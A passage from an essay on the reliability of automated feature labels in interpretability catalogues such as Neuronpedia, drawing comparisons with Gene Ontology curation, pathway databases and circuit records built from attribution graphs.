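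CACAO's challenge rule would suit features because disputes about what activates a feature are easy to test. Someone who doubted the "schema" label on feature 90150 would have to submit a new label and some passages, such as paragraphs from psychology textbooks that use the word. The catalogue would run the passages through the model and show how active the feature was on each. A named reviewer would then decide, and the page would keep the old label, the challenge and the reason for the decision.

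The catalogue could also follow Canto's example and, when a paper reports tests on particular features, email its authors to invite them to label those features. An invitation within a few weeks would probably get more replies than one a year later. Papers discuss only a tiny fraction of all features, so this would add few labels, but they would be among the best tested.

Dated releases matter for feature catalogues too. A researcher might find features related to deception by searching the labels for "deceive" and "lie". If the catalogue later replaced its labels with ones from a newer model, the same search could return different features, and nobody could repeat her study without a copy of the old labels.

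### How long would it take to review 1% of the labels?

One per cent of the roughly 50 million entries on Neuronpedia is 500,000, a little under half the number of experimental annotations in GO. The table uses a working year of 2,000 hours and $100 an hour, the rate Balhoff and Lapp used for curators. The times per feature are guesses that would have to be checked in a pilot.

| Minutes per feature | What the reviewer could do | Hours | Years of work | Cost |
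|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Read the passages and accept or reject the label | 16,667 | 8 | $1.7 million |
| 10 | Also write a few test passages and run them | 83,333 | 42 | $8.3 million |
| 30 | Also change the feature's activity and record the effect | 250,000 | 125 | $25 million |

Ten full-time reviewers spending 10 minutes on each feature would need just over four years to review 1% of the 50 million features, not counting training or second opinions. By EleutherAI's July 2024 estimate, a small model could write labels for all 50 million for about $8,000. Having people review that 1% would cost about a thousand times as much.

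Students could do some of the work. At 10 minutes per feature, a student who spent 20 hours on it during a course could review 120 features, so the job would take about 4,200 students. That is more than five times the number who took part in CACAO over eight years. CACAO had one judge for every 16 annotators, and at that ratio the catalogue would need more than 260 judges.

The result would depend on which features the reviewers checked. A random 1% would be a poor use of their time, because a few hundred random features are enough to estimate how many labels are wrong. Reviewers could more usefully start with features that people already rely on, such as those that papers discuss or users often steer, and features to which labelling models give conflicting labels. But the error rate among these features would not apply to the rest of the catalogue, because researchers probably use features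 with clear labels more often than others.

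## How reliable are the labels in today's feature catalogues?

Interpretability researchers have begun to check samples of labels by hand, on a much smaller scale than a 1% review. They found that between about one in nine and about one in two labels were usable, depending on the dictionary and on what counts as usable. Most labels have probably never been read by a person, and the only evidence of their quality, if any, is a score computed by software.

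### How software scores a label

A label's score measures how well someone can predict from the label alone when the feature is active. A language model, called the scorer, usually makes the predictions. In a method called simulation, the scorer is given the label and some text, and predicts where in the text the feature is active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, as Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. OpenAI scored its neuron explanations this way in 2023.

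Other methods give the scorer a simpler task. In detection, it reads whole passages and picks out those on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, software marks some tokens in each passage, sometimes the ones that activated the feature and sometimes random ones, and the scorer judges whether the marks are right. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of labelling failures by a different group from the enzyme predictor's, also used an embedding score, which needs no scorer. Software turns the label and the passages into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then checks whether the activating passages lie closer to the label than the others.

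Neuronpedia calculates its fuzzing score as

score = (TP ÷ P + TN ÷ N) ÷ 2

A label's score is the average of two shares, the share of correctly marked passages that the scorer accepts and the share of randomly marked passages that it rejects. Neuronpedia uses 100 passages of each kind. If the scorer accepts 90 of the correct ones and rejects 70 of the random ones, the label scores (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.8. A scorer that accepted everything or guessed would get 0.5.

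Two scores with the same name may not be comparable. Neuronpedia puts the random marks in passages on which the feature is inactive, so a scorer with a label about coffee can reject most of them because the passages aren't about coffee. Kim and colleagues put the random marks in passages that do activate the feature, so the scorer has to identify which words activate it.

### What a high score leaves open

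Most features are rarely active, so a label can score well on a balanced test, with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, and still predict poorly on ordinary text. Feature 15291, labelled as concerning the interpretation of machine learning models, is active on 0.012% of tokens, or at most 154 of every 10,000 passages of 128 tokens. Suppose its label scored 0.9 in a detection test, correctly classifying 90% of the passages where the feature is active and 90% of those where it is not. In 10,000 ordinary passages, a reader who relied on the label would find about 139 of the 154 active ones but would also wrongly pick out about 985 others, so only about one in eight of the passages she picked would be correct.

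Even a perfect score would not show that a label is reliable, because a scorer that makes no mistakes on 100 inactive passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, if a reader used the label to find every activating passage, only about a third of the passages they picked out would activate the feature.

A label can also be too broad without losing points. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the data only after "Hello", the label will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score because it is tested on the same data. In an informal check, they had language models turn some labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' real activity. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

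These scores cover only what activates a feature, so they are not evidence of how it affects the output. They also do not show that a label identifies a single feature, since a label like "plural nouns" could score well on every feature that shares it. Researchers also need to know what the same method would score on a network with random weights, a control discussed in the next section.

### An audit of 200 features

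In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to use Neuronpedia's labels as training data and first checked the labels of 200 random features from one dictionary. For each feature, they read the passages that activated it most strongly and then the label. The dictionary has about 262,000 features for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B and is part of Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's public set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models.

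| Finding | Features | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The passages had no coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |

Only 11.5% of the 200 sampled features therefore had a usable label (95% interval about 8% to 17%). Of the 45 features that had a pattern, 22 (49%) had a wrong label. This share is much less certain because the sample is smaller, and its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 63%.

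Meng and colleagues' check was preliminary and done for another purpose, and they do not report whether two people judged each feature or how strict the judges were. Reading only the passages that activate a feature most strongly could also make the feature look worse than it is. One EleutherAI feature had no visible pattern in the text that activated it, but the tokens it promoted showed that it represented female pronouns.

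The audit covers only layer 31 of one model, and that layer may be a poor one. After the audit, Meng and colleagues used a language model to select good pairs of feature and label from twelve dictionaries, four for each of three sizes of Gemma 3. In each model, only the dictionary about halfway through the network had too few good pairs to reach the 24,000 needed for training. In the largest model, that dictionary is the one for layer 31, where fewer than 10% of features passed, compared with at least 19% for layer 16. The rate for layer 16 is still low, but using layer 31 to estimate a rate for the whole catalogue would probably be too pessimistic.

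A feature's position in the dictionary also matters. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, in which the first features have to give a usable reconstruction without the later ones. Meng and colleagues found that good pairs were concentrated among the low-numbered features. Someone browsing the dictionary from the beginning would therefore get a better impression of it than the random sample gives.

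### Is the feature at fault or the label?

A low score can mean a bad label or a feature with no pattern, and the score alone doesn't show which. A better labelling model can replace a bad label, but a feature with no pattern needs a better dictionary, or perhaps no label at all. Language models tend to label such features anyway. One recently scored label on Neuronpedia is a long description of word fragments that "don't consistently correspond to meaningful linguistic boundaries", which suggests that the model found no pattern.

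Kim and colleagues built a tool for separating the two kinds of failure and gave it to three interpretability researchers. They worked on all 16,384 features of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and every feature had three labels, each by a different language model. The researchers sorted features into five categories:

- The labels fit.
- The labels miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending.
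- The labels miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone.
- The feature is noisy, meaning that it has no coherent pattern.
- Two features split one concept along an arbitrary line.

The table combines the two kinds of label failure and the two kinds of feature failure, and adds the 2026 audit for comparison.

| Judge | Feature at fault | Label at fault | Label fits | Wrong labels among sound features |
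|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 200 features | 77.5% | 11% | 11.5% | 49% |
| DECODE, first expert | 44% | 5% | 51% | 9% |
| DECODE, second expert | 45% | 9% | 46% | 16% |
| DECODE, third expert | 47% | 9% | 45% | 16% |

In both studies, bad features were far more common than bad labels on good features. The rates differ widely, for several possible reasons. The Gemma 3 dictionary is 16 times larger. Meng and colleagues judged one label per feature, while the experts could draw on three and saw passages from the feature's whole range of activity.

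The DECODE percentages are less reliable than they look. The experts each labelled for about two hours and gave only 88, 85 and 106 features a final category by hand. A classifier then assigned the other 16,000 or so by their resemblance to those, which is a form of annotation transfer. To check the results, one of the paper's authors, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, judged the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Kim and colleagues scored the experts and the classifier against these judgements, using F1 averaged over the five categories so that rare categories counted as much as common ones. The experts scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier scored 0.23 to 0.29.

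The finding that features are noisy more often than their labels are wrong doesn't depend on the classifier. The experts who sorted features by hand called 16, 20 and 25 of them noisy and found only 5, 9 and 6 with a faulty label. These were not random samples, because the tool selects features that are informative for training the classifier.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by score alone, without human judgement. This method classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The cut-off was an average score of 0.35, which is lenient because guessing should give about 0.5, so a stricter rule would presumably pass fewer noisy features. Still, a catalogue that published only scores could easily present noisy features as labelled ones.

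Some failures can't be found by checking entries one at a time. Feature 13143 in the same dictionary is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 is active on "state". Both labels were accurate, but an expert who compared them noticed that the first feature covers every such word except "state", which looks like a case of absorption.

### Writing new text from the label

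A more demanding test is to write text that should activate the feature if the label is right. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten sentences from each label. They counted a sentence as a success if it raised the feature's activity above half of the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia. They tested 300 features from each of six dictionaries, with labels from several sources. The table gives the percentage of sentences that succeeded.

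| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default labels (GPT-4o mini) | Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Labels by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21 | 40 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34 | 56 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28 | 50 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 38 | 44 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16 | 19 | 19 |

With the default labels, most sentences failed in every dictionary. These failure rates do not measure how often labels are wrong, because a noisy feature would fail the test whatever its label, and a true but vague label would pass only some of the time.

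He and colleagues show two features whose labels scored zero. Feature 1943, in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a sentence about HTML buttons did not activate it. The label was too general, because the feature responds to the programming language Dart. A sentence about Dart's libraries activated it more strongly than anything in Neuronpedia's records. For feature 31936, in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 gave the wrong label, third-person verbs ending in "-s". The feature responds to "Hates" in film titles.

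The default label for the Dart feature is too broad, whereas most of the wrong labels that Schnoes and colleagues found in protein databases were too specific. Feature catalogues also contain labels that are too specific. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a feature of Llama 3.1 8B labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that was just as active on a photographer's exposure settings. The right label was probably "exposure", in any sense, and the labelling model had narrowed it to the cases it saw.

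The feature in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper, number 30028 in layer 29, is labelled "references to coffee", but it is active on "coff", a token that also begins "coffin". When they suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as being about Morocco, was active on "mor" and so also on "morsel" and "morals".

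Ronge and colleagues take these cases as evidence against the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts, because a string of letters is not a concept. The cases are less damaging for a catalogue, because the "coff" feature is consistent in what activates it and in what it does, and the label "the token 'coff'" would describe it correctly. The labelling model got it wrong because most text containing "coff" is about coffee. Testing the label on a few passages about coffins would have exposed the mistake.

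The same study found three features in different layers with exactly the same label, "references to coffee". They were active on different words in one text, and raising their activity had different effects. Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to fit each label and measured all five features on all the phrases. They expected each feature to respond most to its own set, but the results did not fit this pattern. One feature, labelled as concerning drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to "coffee" on its own but did respond to words after "cup of", including in "cup of poison".

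A program could catch some bad labels without reading any text. One feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens, although hardly any text is about climate change. Neuronpedia already records how often each feature is active, so it could flag every narrow label on a feature that is active almost everywhere. Artamonova and colleagues found errors in Swiss-Prot similarly, by looking for entries that broke a general rule.

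These examples are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are, because Ronge and colleagues chose which features to examine. They argue that for safety work, even a few easily found failures are cause for concern.

### Where automated labels do well

In the two smaller models in the table above, labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 raised the success rate by about 18 to 22 percentage points over the default labels. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B they hardly helped, which suggests that the features or the test cause much of the failure there. A catalogue's error rate goes out of date when a better model rewrites the labels, so it should be published with the name of the labelling model.

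This also casts some doubt on how much of the problem DECODE attributed to noisy features. Its experts appear to have worked on the dictionary in the second row of the table, and the classifier trained on their judgements classed about 43% to 46% of that dictionary's features as noisy. He and colleagues also ran an easier test, which a label passes if text written from it activates the feature more than unrelated text does. In this dictionary, 70% of the default labels passed, as did 86% of the newer models' labels. This test is lenient, since a noisy feature could pass by being weakly active on almost anything. But some of the "noisy" features may have patterns that the models used in DECODE, one of them GPT-4o mini, failed to detect.

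Ronge and colleagues also report labels that held up. A feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" was active on such words, and raising its activity made the model give a cheerful sentence about summer a sorrowful ending. Another coffee feature, in layer 18, responded to the topic in English, German and Japanese.

The strongest evidence that labels can describe real behaviour comes from Dugan and colleagues, who used features to detect text written by AI. For each feature that contributed to a verdict, they gave a language model only the label and told it to rewrite the document without whatever the label described. If the label is right, the feature's activity should change and other features should change little. On peer reviews, the targeted feature's activity shifted by 0.55 to 0.74 on a normalised scale, while the other features shifted by 0.07 to 0.14. The detector's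 verdict moved in the expected direction for 89% to 99% of the features, compared with 60% to 81% on a more varied collection of texts. These results cover only labels that had already scored above 0.7, and many of the most important ones were as simple as "the word 'thorough'".

Comparisons with people are scarce, apart from OpenAI's 2023 finding that people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did. The closest recent result comes from He and colleagues, who had three annotators each read 50 labels and choose, for each label, which of two texts activated the feature. An annotator who guessed would get 25 right on average.

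| Source of the label | Right answers out of 50 (average) |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 |
| He and colleagues' own labelling model | 43.7 |

The order matches that of the automatic tests, which is some evidence that the tests measure something useful to people. But none of these studies had people write labels for the same features, so we still don't know whether a careful human labeller would beat the current models.

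### When labels train other labellers

Meng and colleagues, like He and colleagues, trained a labelling model on existing labels. Both models take a feature's direction as input instead of passages that activate the feature. The researchers added the direction to a language model's internal activity, gave the model a fixed prompt such as "The target concept is:", and trained it to complete the prompt with the feature's label. The trained model can label a new feature without a search for activating text.

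Errors in one dictionary's labels can spread to others when those labels are used to train a labelling model. Meng and colleagues trained such a model on 48,000 labels from one Gemma 3 dictionary and then used it, without further training, to label a second dictionary for the same layer. With a small added network that converts directions between models, it also labelled features of two smaller versions of Gemma 3. They warn that their model may inherit errors from its training labels and that nobody should treat its output as verified.

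Wrong labels would spread differently through a trained model than between proteins, where they are copied intact and the damage grows with the database. The trained model gets a new direction each time, so it need not repeat a wrong label it saw once. Random mistakes may largely cancel out in training, but systematic ones, such as describing the topic of a passage instead of the word that matters, are more likely to carry over. In a few of Meng and colleagues' examples, the model improved on Neuronpedia's labels. For a feature consistently most active on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model wrote "forever".

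How far mistakes spread also depends on what the researchers do before training. Meng and colleagues first filtered the labels in two rounds. In the first, a language model read each label paired with up to 12 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the passages were and how specific the label was. Pairs that passed went through a stricter second round, in which they had to score at least 4 on both ratings and the label had to match at least 87.5% of the passages. Meng and colleagues then read 50 of the surviving pairs and found them "generally" sound.

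The filter is sensible, but the final check covered only 50 pairs. Even if all of them had been right, the true error rate could be as high as 6%, or nearly 2,900 of the 48,000 training labels. The filter also relied on the strongest passages, so it would probably pass the coffee label on the "coff" feature. The model's evaluation used labels of the same kind. The model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 81% of the test features, depending on the test set, and the judge counted a broader, narrower or closely associated concept as agreement. Some of that agreement could be with mistaken labels, as with the enzyme predictor tested mostly on TrEMBL's labels.

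He and colleagues first trained a model on Neuronpedia's default labels, treating them as correct, and describe no filter for this stage. The model then proposed six labels for a feature, another model wrote four short texts from each label, and the researchers measured how strongly the texts activated the feature. Further training favoured the labels whose texts activated it strongly. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 34% for the default labels and 58% for the final model's, which suggests that testing corrected many of the faults the model had inherited from the default labels.

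This training has its own bias, because it rewards labels for producing the strongest activity, not for covering everything that activates the feature. When He and colleagues increased the number of proposed labels from two to ten, the sentences succeeded more often, but the labels matched the feature's effect on the output less well. They think the labels had become too narrow.

Dugan and colleagues did not train a labelling model, but their detector uses labels to justify its verdicts on people's writing, so a wrong label could mislead a teacher or an editor. They therefore discarded every feature whose label scored below a threshold, which was 0.7 in their main tests. Unlike Meng and colleagues, they wrote each label from 10 documents and scored it on 50. In their best system, the filter barely reduced accuracy.

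### A larger audit

None of these studies gives an error rate for a whole catalogue. A random audit could provide one. To estimate a share to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditors need

n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,070 features

The 0.25 is the worst case, a share near one half. The studies above suggest the following procedure:

1. Draw the features at random from a dated release, and record the dictionary, layer, feature number and labelling model for each.
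2. Show two reviewers passages from the feature's whole range of activity, along with some similar passages on which it is inactive. Do not show them the label yet.
3. Each reviewer writes her own description, or records that she sees no pattern.
4. Reveal the label. The reviewers mark it as right, too broad, too narrow or wrong.
5. Write new passages that test the limits of the label, such as coffins for a coffee label, and run them through the model.
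6. A third reviewer settles disagreements, and the auditors publish every verdict with the rate of agreement.

Reviewers should write their own descriptions before seeing a label, because the label can influence what they see. One DECODE expert read the models' descriptions before the passages and later reversed three verdicts. The two who started with the passages did not have this problem. Two reviewers are necessary because experts disagree. The DECODE experts differed mainly over how strict to be, and combining all three raised their score from about 0.4 to 0.62.

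If only 22.5% of the features in a sample of 1,070 had a pattern, as in Meng and colleagues' audit, auditors would have about 240 left for judging the labels on sound features, with a margin of error of about six points. Narrowing the margin to three points would take a sample of about 4,700. A single sample from all of Neuronpedia would also consist mostly of features from the largest dictionaries, and its average might not describe any one dictionary. Auditors could compare ten dictionaries by drawing 385 features from each, with a margin of five points for each dictionary.

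If two reviewers each spent 10 minutes on each of the 1,070 features, they would take about 360 hours in all. At $100 an hour, that is a modest $36,000, not counting the third reviewer's time. Ten minutes may be more than the reading alone requires. The author who checked DECODE's 233 features took about eight hours, or two minutes each, but had a language model's draft verdict and reasons to consult.

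## What do pathway databases suggest for recording circuits?

An audit would show how far to trust each label, but it would examine features one at a time. A language model's answer depends on many features that raise or lower one another's activity. A circuit is a set of such features and the causal links between them. The closest thing in biology is a pathway, a series of molecular steps by which a cell does something, such as making an amino acid. An ordinary GO annotation cannot describe a pathway because it attaches one term to one gene product and doesn't record which products act on which others.

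### Causal models in the Gene Ontology

GO now has a second kind of record for this purpose, the GO Causal Activity Model (GO-CAM). Its basic unit is an activity, which combines one gene product's molecular function with the place in the cell where it happens and the larger process it belongs to. According to Aleksander and colleagues, curators can also specify the cell type, the tissue or the phase of the cell's life. They then connect the activities with links from a fixed vocabulary. One activity can "directly provide input for", "directly positively regulate" or "directly negatively regulate" another. The link "causally upstream of" covers connections that nobody can describe more exactly.

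GO's model of how fruit flies make the amino acid serine is a simple example. According to FlyBase's *L-SERINE BIOSYNTHESIS* (2026), flies make serine in the cytosol, the fluid part of the cell, from a substance that forms when cells break down sugar. *D-3-Phosphoglycerate Dehydrogenase* (Grant, 2018) describes the three enzymes of this route, which all organisms that do not photosynthesise share. The table also lists the fly genes for two of these enzymes, taken from STRING, a protein database.

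| Step | Activity | Fly gene | Starts with | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phosphoglycerate dehydrogenase | – | 3-phosphoglycerate | 3-phosphohydroxypyruvate |
| 2 | Phosphoserine aminotransferase | CG11899 | 3-phosphohydroxypyruvate | 3-phosphoserine |
| 3 | Phosphoserine phosphatase | aay | 3-phosphoserine | Serine |

Each step produces a substance that the next step uses, so the link between them is "directly provides input for". GO draws genes as rectangles and substances as ovals, and clicking on a gene shows its annotations and the evidence for them.

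Other models need the regulating links. *The Gene Ontology Resource* reproduces a model of how the worm *C. elegans* defends its gut against bacteria. In this model, a phosphatase inhibits the kinase pmk-1 in the cytosol, which reduces the activity of the transcription factor atf-7 in the nucleus. Grant notes that serine inhibits the first enzyme in its own synthesis in some organisms but not in others, so a curator could not copy the fly model of serine synthesis to another species without checking for this link.

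Every part of a GO-CAM needs evidence, including the links. Software checks the models as curators build them, and its rules specify which kinds of evidence each statement can have. A statement can have several pieces of evidence, and *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* describes this as an advantage over ordinary annotations because it may help users judge how confident to be. But curators can include a link without an experiment on the link itself. For example, if one enzyme makes a substance and another in the same place uses it, a curator can infer the link from the two activities.

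By July 2025 GO had 1,571 of these pathway models, nearly five times as many as three years before. The number of models is a poor guide to how many gene products they cover. The 907 human models cover only 1,606 different gene products, because many models share genes, while the 81 for fission yeast cover 873.

### Reactome's step-by-step diagrams

Reactome, an older database of human pathways, records the same biology in more detail. Its basic unit is a reaction, which *Enzyme Databases in the Era of Omics and Artificial Intelligence* describes as any event that turns inputs into outputs, such as two proteins binding, a complex falling apart or a protein changing shape. Reactome had about 15,000 reactions in 2023. It gives a substance a separate identifier for each place in the cell, so ADP in the cytosol and ADP in the nucleus are different entries.

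*Reactome and the Gene Ontology* (Good, Van Auken and colleagues, 2021) describes software that converted 11,570 Reactome reactions into GO-CAM activities, of which only 3,593 were complete. Many of the others lacked a gene product that carries out the activity, because Reactome treats the partners in a binding event as equals, while GO-CAM requires a curator to decide which partner acts on the other. The software also converted 11,726 connections between reactions, but could label 5,435 of them (46%) only with the vague link "causally upstream of".

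A GO-CAM is easier to read and shows how each activity affects the next, but it may omit the physical mechanism. Reactome includes the mechanism, but a reader may have to work out the direction of influence from a much larger diagram.

### What PomBase found by joining its models

Carme and colleagues at PomBase published their first 36 GO-CAMs in January 2025 and had 115 by December. The 115 models cover 1,296 gene products, just over a quarter of fission yeast's proteins. The team has also joined all the models into one network, called the Mega Model. In 2021 the GO-CAM format could not express a link between two models, but curators can now connect models where they overlap. *Building high-quality Genome-Scale Metabolic Models for Drosophila using the Gene Ontology* (Zaru, Attrill and colleagues, 2025) does this for the fruit fly by matching reactions that two models share.

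Joining the models revealed activities that must exist but have no known gene. Most of these are transporters. If one pathway makes a chemical in one part of the cell and another pathway uses it somewhere else, some protein must carry it across. Another activity without a known gene is allantoinase, an enzyme in nitrogen metabolism. Biologists detected it in fission yeast more than 40 years ago and named the gene *all1*, but nobody has located the gene in the genome. PomBase lists these activities with the substrate, product, location and pathway of each, and it lists an unstudied protein, Hhy1, as a candidate for allantoinase.

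The joined model also revealed contradictions. Some genes belong to a chain of steps that the cell apparently cannot live without, yet the yeast survives when biologists remove those genes. Either another protein can do the same step, or the chain is wrong. A curator looking at one gene would have no reason to notice the problem, because each annotation could be correct on its own.

### Attribution graphs

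The main current way of drawing a circuit in a language model is the attribution graph. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues). They make a graph in roughly these steps:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, on the network. Instead of rebuilding the activity at one point, a transcoder imitates a part of the network, the layers that process each token separately.
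2. They run one prompt through the network and record which features are active on each token. They also record the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.
3. They hold the attention pattern fixed at its recorded values. Each feature's influence on a later feature is then a simple product, its activity multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. They remove the weakest influences, group similar features by hand and name the groups.

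The nodes of the finished graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate next tokens and "error nodes", which represent what the transcoder did not reproduce. The edges are the influences between nodes and can be positive or negative, much like the regulating links in a GO-CAM.

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". To test this step, they suppressed the Texas features in the original network and put in features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step because they changed the network itself, not the transcoder. They also found signs of a shortcut that skips the middle step.

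A graph describes one prompt. It leaves out inactive features, even though the suppression of one of them may be the reason for an answer. Because the attention pattern is held fixed, the graph cannot show why a token drew on one earlier token and not another. In July 2025 another Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues), partly filled this gap by tracing the attention between two tokens to pairs of features, one on each token.

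The transcoder may also reach the network's answer by a different route. A model with its layers replaced by the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The error nodes correct for this on the prompt being studied, but are themselves unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published graphs are the successes. Any wrong feature labels also carry over into the graph.

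### How a circuit can mislead

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that circuits are less reliable than they look. Circuits often fail to generalise beyond the inputs on which researchers found them, and small choices in the experiment can change which circuit researchers find. In toy networks small enough to search exhaustively, researchers have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

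One cause is redundancy. Suppose a network has two routes to an answer, and either is enough alone. If a researcher disables one, the answer stays the same, and she may conclude that the route does nothing. If she instead looks for the smallest set of parts that preserves the answer, she will find only one route, and which one depends on where her search starts. She has to disable both to discover that there are two.

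This kind of redundancy probably hid the role of the mouse protein Cadps until biologists removed CAPS2 too. It may also explain why PomBase has non-essential genes in essential pathways.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better statistics alone will not settle which explanation is right when several fit the evidence equally well. In that case, a researcher should report all of them or run interventions that tell them apart. Preferring the simplest does not always help, since two explanations may be equally simple.

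### Controls on random networks

The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number.

The same can happen with a neural network that has random weights and so has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomised. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could use the activity to predict this with some success. A standard correction would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because it probably depends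 on the words of the reviews, which still affect the activity in a random network.

Researchers have also obtained plausible circuits and features from random networks. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised language models and found that automatic scoring rated the feature labels about as highly as those for trained models. Such a label may be accurate, because a feature in a random network can be active on "coffee" simply because the token is in the text. But the score then gives no evidence that the network learned anything about coffee, which is usually what a reader of the catalogue wants to know.

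A random-network control runs the whole analysis again on a network of the same design with random weights. Researchers can also randomise just one block of layers, to test whether the result depends on that block, or use a copy of the network from early in training. If a circuit has some score for how well it explains the behaviour, the chance of a random network doing as well is

p = (1 + k) ÷ (1 + B)

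where B is the number of randomised networks and k is how many of them score at least as high. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 0.05.

Testing at the 0.05 level might be enough for a single paper, but not for a catalogue. Among 1,000 worthless circuits, about 50 would pass by chance. A strict correction for 1,000 tests would need 19,999 random networks for each circuit. It would be more practical to publish each circuit's score beside the random networks' scores, so readers can see how large the gap is.

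*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many controls take little compute because they need no retraining. Attribution graphs are an exception, since a random network would need its own transcoder. A partial control that takes less compute would be to repeat the intervention with random features of similar activity. If replacing those also changed "Austin" to another city, the result for the Texas features would be much weaker evidence for the circuit.

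### What a circuit record would need

*Semantic representation of neural circuit knowledge in Caenorhabditis elegans* proposes extending the GO-CAM format beyond molecules to circuits of nerve cells in the worm. The table sketches how a similar record might look for the Dallas graph.

| Field | Counterpart in pathway databases | Entry for the Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Gene products with permanent identifiers | Each feature's number, dictionary and token, and the group it was put in |
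| Links | Relations from a fixed vocabulary | The Texas group raises the features that promote "Austin" |
| Evidence for each link | Evidence code and reference | "Calculated from the graph" or "confirmed by intervention", with the size of the change |
| Inputs covered | Species, cell type and phase | The kind of prompt, the number tested and the number on which the swap worked |
| Control | None | The same analysis on random networks, and the same swap with random features |
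| Known gaps | PomBase's list of missing activities | The share of influence from error nodes, the unexplained attention, the possible shortcut |
| Version | Release date | The model, transcoder and software, with the date |

Most links in a graph would have only calculated evidence, because researchers usually test a few groups of features rather than every link. The field for inputs would need the most new work. A record of one prompt should cover only that prompt. To cover all questions about the capital of a city's state, the researcher would have to test prompts drawn at random from that set. Even if the swap worked on all 60 prompts tested, it could still fail on nearly 5% of the rest (at 95% confidence).

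A catalogue could also join its graphs where they share features, as PomBase joins its models. A feature that appears in many graphs, but gets most of its activity from error nodes in all of them, would be worth listing as a gap. If one feature raises another in one graph but lowers it in a second, someone should find out why.

### Are circuits too dependent on context to record?

Some interpretability researchers may object that such a record would apply only to the prompt it was made from. The serine pathway has the same three steps in flies and mammals, but in a language model, different wording can activate different features and produce a different attention pattern. A faithful catalogue might therefore need one circuit per sentence, which would make it useless as a reference.

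Biological pathways also depend on context, which GO-CAM handles by recording the cell type and phase. This works because cell types are stable categories that biologists can recognise. Nobody has a comparable list of contexts for prompts, and a human category such as "questions about capitals" may not correspond to one in the network.

Some evidence suggests that parts of circuits recur. Lindsey and colleagues found features for adding particular digits that were active both in plain sums and in quite different text, such as tables of measurements where the next number depended on the same addition. A catalogue could start with recurring pieces like these, since a record of one would apply to many prompts.

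Researchers can measure how much of a circuit recurs across prompts. They could take a published circuit, run its interventions on prompts increasingly different from the original, and record where the interventions stop working. If they work over a wide range, the catalogue should give the circuit a lasting entry. If they fail after small changes, it should store the prompts, interventions and code, and regenerate the circuit when needed, as GO regenerates its automatic annotations.

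## Is a feature enough like a gene for the comparison to hold?

A circuit record identifies features by number, so it lasts only as long as those features do. Genes exist independently of any record. Databases sometimes describe a gene wrongly, as they did with interleukin-14, but biologists can check the DNA and correct the entry. A feature, however, doesn't exist until researchers train a dictionary. If they train another on the same network, they may get different features, and they can't use either dictionary to correct the other.

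### Training the same dictionary twice

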